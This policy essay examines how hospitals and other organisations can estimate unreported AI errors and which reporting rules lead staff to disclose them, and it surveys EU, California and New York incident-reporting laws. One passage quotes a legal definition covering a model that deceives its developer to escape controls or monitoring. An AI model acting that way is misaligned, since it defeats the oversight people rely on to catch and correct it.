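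estimated total = (errors on list A × errors on list B) ÷ errors on both lists = (60 × 50) ÷ 15 = 200.

The two lists contain 95 different errors, so the method estimates that another 105 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change an error's chance of being on the other, which is doubtful for AI errors. Economic models of self-reporting predict that people report the mistakes others would probably have found, which would make the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low. If 30 errors were on both lists instead of 15, the estimate would fall to 100. Failing to match reports of the same error makes the estimate too high. If a client complains about a "typing error" and the employee reports the same mistake as an AI error, the organisation may count two errors. With ten matches instead of 15, the estimate rises to 300.

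More seriously, some errors may have no chance of appearing on either list. Suppose there are really 400 errors, half in documents that clients read closely and half in summaries that nobody opens after filing. Clients won't complain about the errors in the summaries, and staff won't discover them. The lists still contain 60 and 50 errors, with 15 in common, so the estimate is still 200. That may be a good estimate of the errors in documents that people reread, but it misses the 200 in the summaries. A third list, such as complaints from the clients' own lawyers, wouldn't help, because the lawyers don't read the summaries either.

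Charlotin's database and the AI Incident Database both depend largely on errors that became public, often because a judge wrote about them. Comparing the two could help estimate how many publicly known cases both had missed, but not how many false citations lawyers had found and kept quiet about. A random audit avoids this weakness because any document could be selected, including those nobody would otherwise have read again.

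## Reporting rules for AI errors and what speaks for each

An audit can estimate how many AI errors a hospital has missed, but it covers only a sample and usually comes late. To fix a particular error quickly, the hospital needs whoever found it to report it. Whether that person does so depends partly on which of four rules the hospital has adopted: full punishment, full immunity (blame-free reporting that covers even careless errors), just culture, or a reduced penalty for reporting promptly.

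### One missing allergy

Suppose a hospital doctor signs a discharge summary that an AI tool drafted from the patient's notes. Two days later she notices that it leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. The patient's family doctor already has the summary and might rely on it when prescribing.

Almost any doctor would correct the summary and warn the family doctor at once. That protects this patient, but if she doesn't also tell the hospital, it won't learn that its tool leaves out allergies. Ten doctors could each quietly fix the same kind of error before an eleventh misses it and an allergic patient gets penicillin.

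To compare the rules, suppose the full penalty is 10. If the patient comes to no harm, assume a 5% chance that someone discovers the doctor kept quiet, which makes her expected penalty for hiding the error 0.5. If the patient has an allergic reaction, investigators will probably look at the summary, so assume the chance of discovery rises to 60% and her expected penalty to 6. Under just culture, she thinks there is a 10% chance that a review panel will call her reckless and impose the full penalty. The reduced-penalty rule cuts the full penalty by 80%.

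| Rule | Average cost of reporting | Cheaper choice if nobody is harmed (hiding costs 0.5) | Cheaper choice after a reaction (hiding costs 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full punishment | 10 | Hide | Hide |
| Full immunity | 0 | Report | Report |
| Just culture | 1 | Hide | Report |
| 80% reduction | 2 | Hide | Report |

For a near miss, only full immunity gives reporting a lower expected penalty than staying silent. A reduced penalty would work only if the reduction were above 95%, and just culture only if the doctor thought a finding of recklessness was less likely than discovery. Once the patient has been harmed, discovery is much more likely, so less generous rules are enough.

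These figures leave out the doctor's conscience and her professional duty to report. They also leave out embarrassment, which could keep her quiet about a near miss even under full immunity.

### What the doctor, the patient and the hospital get

Under any of the rules, the patient is owed a warning and a correct record. If the error did harm, the patient is also owed an explanation and compensation. The rules differ in how likely the patient is to get these.

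Under full punishment, a doctor gains nothing by reporting an error. An injured patient may want someone held accountable for the harm, and this rule allows for that, but only if the error becomes known. A doctor who fully explains the error to the patient also gives evidence against herself. The hospital learns mainly about errors that hurt someone or that another person noticed.

Full immunity assures the doctor that she won't be disciplined and gives the hospital the best chance of hearing about near misses. If enough doctors report, the hospital might find that the tool overlooks allergies recorded in free-text notes. The patient gets an explanation from a doctor who has less to fear. But a patient who was harmed because a doctor never opened the record may find it unfair that the doctor faces no discipline.

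Under just culture, the hospital can tell that patient whether it thinks the doctor was reckless, and why. The doctor is protected if the panel believes her error was honest. Doctors who are unsure how the panel will judge them are the least likely to report, and they may include those who sign drafts without reading the record. In that case, the hospital would know least about signing without reading, which is the habit it most needs to change.

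A reduced penalty for prompt reporting spares the doctor a judgment about her character and shows the patient that the error had some consequence. It also means the hospital learns of errors quickly. But it is hard to decide when the reporting period should start. If it starts when the doctor signs the summary, she has little reason to report an error she finds a week later. If it starts when she notices the error, often only she knows when that was.

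A hospital can also combine the rules by granting immunity for near misses and applying just culture or a reduced penalty once someone has been hurt. But the doctor may report what seems to be a near miss on Monday, before anyone knows that the patient took penicillin on Sunday. She can rely on the promise of immunity only if her protection depends on what she knew when she reported.

### Choices within the rules

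*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries. It finds that few systems try both to learn from errors and to hold people accountable, because the two aims often require opposite designs. A hospital that wants to do both may need two systems.

Fear of being identified is a major reason people don't report errors, and according to Wei and Heim it persists even in anonymous systems. If the allergy report is anonymous, the hospital can't ask the doctor which notes the tool had read, or check that she warned the family doctor. If the report is confidential, a small team knows who she is and can phone her, but must keep her name from her managers. ARI (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, suggests a similar option for a national system, where contributors could reveal their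 identity only to the staff who run it. Confidentiality seems better for the allergy case, though a doctor who doesn't trust the team may only report anonymously.

**An independent recipient.** An outside recipient can earn the kind of trust that pilots placed in NASA, and it has less reason to discourage reports. Wei and Heim note that a regulator may not want reports that make it look bad. However, an outside body can't switch off the hospital's tool, so it has to pass the warning on quickly without revealing who sent it. Independence also doesn't guarantee that organisations will take part. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on the one for aviation, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

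**Near misses.** Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A system that accepted only reports of harm would have excluded that 82%. Wei and Heim also describe a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

With AI drafts, though, there could be too many near misses to report. A doctor may fix several mistakes in every draft summary before signing it, and filling out a form for each would take longer than writing the summary herself. The hospital could instead have software compare drafts with signed versions, and ask for reports only when an error remains in the signed version.

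If a patient's lawyer can obtain the error report for a lawsuit, the doctor may write a vague one or none, and the hospital's lawyers may prefer it that way. If the lawyer can't obtain it, the patient may lose the only frank account of what happened. One compromise is to keep the report confidential but still let the patient obtain the original summary, the correction and the tool's logs, and still require the hospital to explain the error. Access to these records helps only patients who know that something went wrong, so the duty to explain matters more than access to the report.

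The line between an honest error and a failure to check is harder to draw for AI than for most tools. The doctor could always have compared the draft with the record, so a strict panel could treat nearly every AI error as a failure to check. The substitution test used in aviation, which asks whether a similar colleague could have made the same mistake, can be too lenient. A panel using it would excuse everyone on a ward where all the staff sign drafts unread because they have no time to check them.

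The hospital could list in advance what a doctor must compare with the record, such as allergies and doses, and allow time to do it. Staff would then know what counts as careless, which is fairer to them. But the doctor in the example would also know that she had broken the rule, which would give her more reason to hide the missing allergy. The hospital would therefore also need to grant immunity for near misses if it wants to hear about them.

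### Objections to immunity

The most common objection to immunity is that people will take less care if they can escape punishment by reporting. This objection is much stronger for errors that do harm than for near misses. In the example, the doctor faced an average penalty of only 0.5 for hiding a near miss, so full immunity would remove very little deterrence. After an allergic reaction she faced a penalty of 6, and promising to cancel it would remove a real reason to check. Supporters of immunity can reply that having to explain an error may also encourage checking, though the evidence for that is weaker among professionals.

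Immunity could also protect people who are persistently careless. A doctor might sign every draft unread and file a report whenever she later noticed a problem. American aviation refuses the waiver for five years after a violation, but this rule would suit hospitals badly, because a doctor who signs 200 summaries a month could lose her protection almost immediately. The Danish approach of retraining controllers or taking them off duty, but not as a punishment, is more promising, though a doctor may not see much difference between being taken off duty and being punished. To apply this approach, someone has to know that the same doctor has filed 12 reports, which is another reason to prefer confidential reports to anonymous ones.

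The objection about victims is harder to answer. A patient who nearly died may feel that the hospital has traded justice for information. A partial answer is that the hospital can compensate the patient without punishing the doctor. The University of Michigan's hospital paid patients when it found its care at fault. A hospital can also tell the patient what it has changed.

A no-fault fund would go further and pay injured patients without asking whether anyone was careless. Suppose missing allergies injure ten patients a year. If only three can prove carelessness and each receives $50,000, the total is $150,000 and the other seven get nothing. A fund could spend the same $150,000 to pay all ten $15,000 each. The three who would have won in court would each get $35,000 less, so the fund would need a bigger budget to compensate everyone well.

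A hospital that pays for each injury has a reason to fix its tool, but also a reason to discourage reports. If all hospitals instead pay a flat fee into a shared fund, both reasons become weaker.

Compensation doesn't satisfy a patient who wants the doctor disciplined. Just culture offers that patient more than immunity does, but some doctors who fear discipline will not report errors. If their silence means that the AI tool injures more patients, immunity may be better for patients as a group, even though it is worse for the one already hurt. That argument depends on the hospital acting on the reports. If it files them and does nothing about the tool, the injured patient loses the chance to see the doctor disciplined, and other patients are no safer.

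### What AI laws require

Recent AI laws place their main reporting duties on the companies that build or supply AI, and do little to settle what happens to a doctor who reports her own mistake.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
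| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | |
| Start date | August 2026, though key rules on high-risk systems start later | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Would a missing allergy count? | Only if it led to serious harm and the tool was high-risk | No | No |

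Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. If the doctor catches the missing allergy in time, nobody has to report the error. The deadline for reporting a serious incident starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (here, normally the hospital) becomes aware of it, so in practice reporting under a law aimed at companies still depends on the doctor telling someone.

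The EU has also postponed many of the rules around this duty. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, while the requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much providers have to report before then. Once the rules apply, they will generally exempt systems already on the market unless the maker significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

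A summary tool may not count as high-risk. If it is a medical device, Article 73 requires reporting only for breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries fall under separate medical device rules. The European Commission published draft guidance on this reporting duty in September 2025, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft alongside the new dates.

Some reports go to a body that can also punish the company. A company that makes both an AI system and its underlying general-purpose model reports to the EU's AI Office, which can investigate and fine it. American pilots distrusted their regulator's own reporting programme because it had the same arrangement. The Commission tells makers of the most powerful general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This gives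 companies some reassurance, but it doesn't help a doctor whose employer may punish her.

Article 73 gives no immunity to a user who reports. EU whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the Act, so they might help a doctor who reveals that a supplier broke the law, but they do not guarantee her leniency for failing to check a summary herself.

The American laws are further from her situation. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four events:

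- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- developers lose control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

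The last of these doesn't require any harm, so the law covers some near misses, but only extreme ones. New York adopted the same definition. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the state's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A missing allergy fits none of the four descriptions, even if the patient dies. SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover the doctor either, because the doctor isn't exposing misconduct at an AI company.

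### Proposals for mixed systems

Several proposals would cover ordinary errors by combining compulsory and voluntary reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recommends three channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, professionals could report others voluntarily, and the public would have a simple channel of its own. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. In the allergy example, the software company or the hospital might have to report a serious injury, the doctor could report the near miss, and the patient could report either.

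Their main evidence that voluntary reporting isn't enough comes from New York hospitals. The state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 from the state over a similar period. But the voluntary system covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. If the state's list was broader, part of the gap reflects that difference in scope. The compulsory system also put the duty to report on hospitals, which can't report an error that a doctor has kept to herself.

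Wei and Heim likewise see a role for both kinds of reporting. They suggest that companies report severe incidents soon after discovery and add details later, and that near misses be reported through voluntary channels. They doubt that aviation's voluntary system would transfer easily to AI, because developers compete fiercely and AI causes harm in many industries.

They also cite better evidence for compulsory reporting than a count of reports. Kesari (2023) found that when American states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%. Complaints come from victims, so companies couldn't lower the number by keeping quiet. But the details of the rule mattered, because where states exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Similarly, if a hospital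 exempted "minor drafting errors", staff might classify a missing allergy as one and not report it.

In a European survey cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A doctor will probably also report a problem to the hospital's own staff before any national body, so a national reporting system would depend on what hospitals and suppliers do with the complaints they receive.

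Policy advice to California was similar to CSET's, with compulsory reporting for developers, voluntary reporting for users, and a narrow initial list of harms. According to the advice, people often fail to report even when the law requires it, and safe harbors or other incentives could help.

Shrishak (2023) proposes more protection for people who report. In a passage quoted by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, he describes a voluntary database of AI near misses, run by a trusted third party and open to both developers and users. Reporters' identities would stay confidential, and they would receive proof that they had reported and limited immunity from fines. The doctor could show a regulator her proof if the patient later came to harm, but the hospital could still discipline her unless it had agreed to the same terms.

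Governments and companies have been slow to build such systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. According to *What the evidence list actually defines*, by the software company TinyFish, an industry scheme called SAFE was still under consultation in August 2026 and had no independent recipient and no safe harbor for companies that disclose.

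A hospital could test protected reporting without waiting for a national system. It would add a question about AI to its existing incident form and promise immunity for near misses in some wards but not others. A doctor who quietly corrects a summary leaves two versions in the patient's record, so the hospital could count the corrected summaries and see what share were reported. This would be an unusually good measure of hidden errors, because a doctor who corrects a mistake must have noticed it. The hospital would have to promise not to use the corrections to discipline doctors. Otherwise they might stop amending summaries and phone the family doctor instead, leaving the wrong version on file for the next prescriber.
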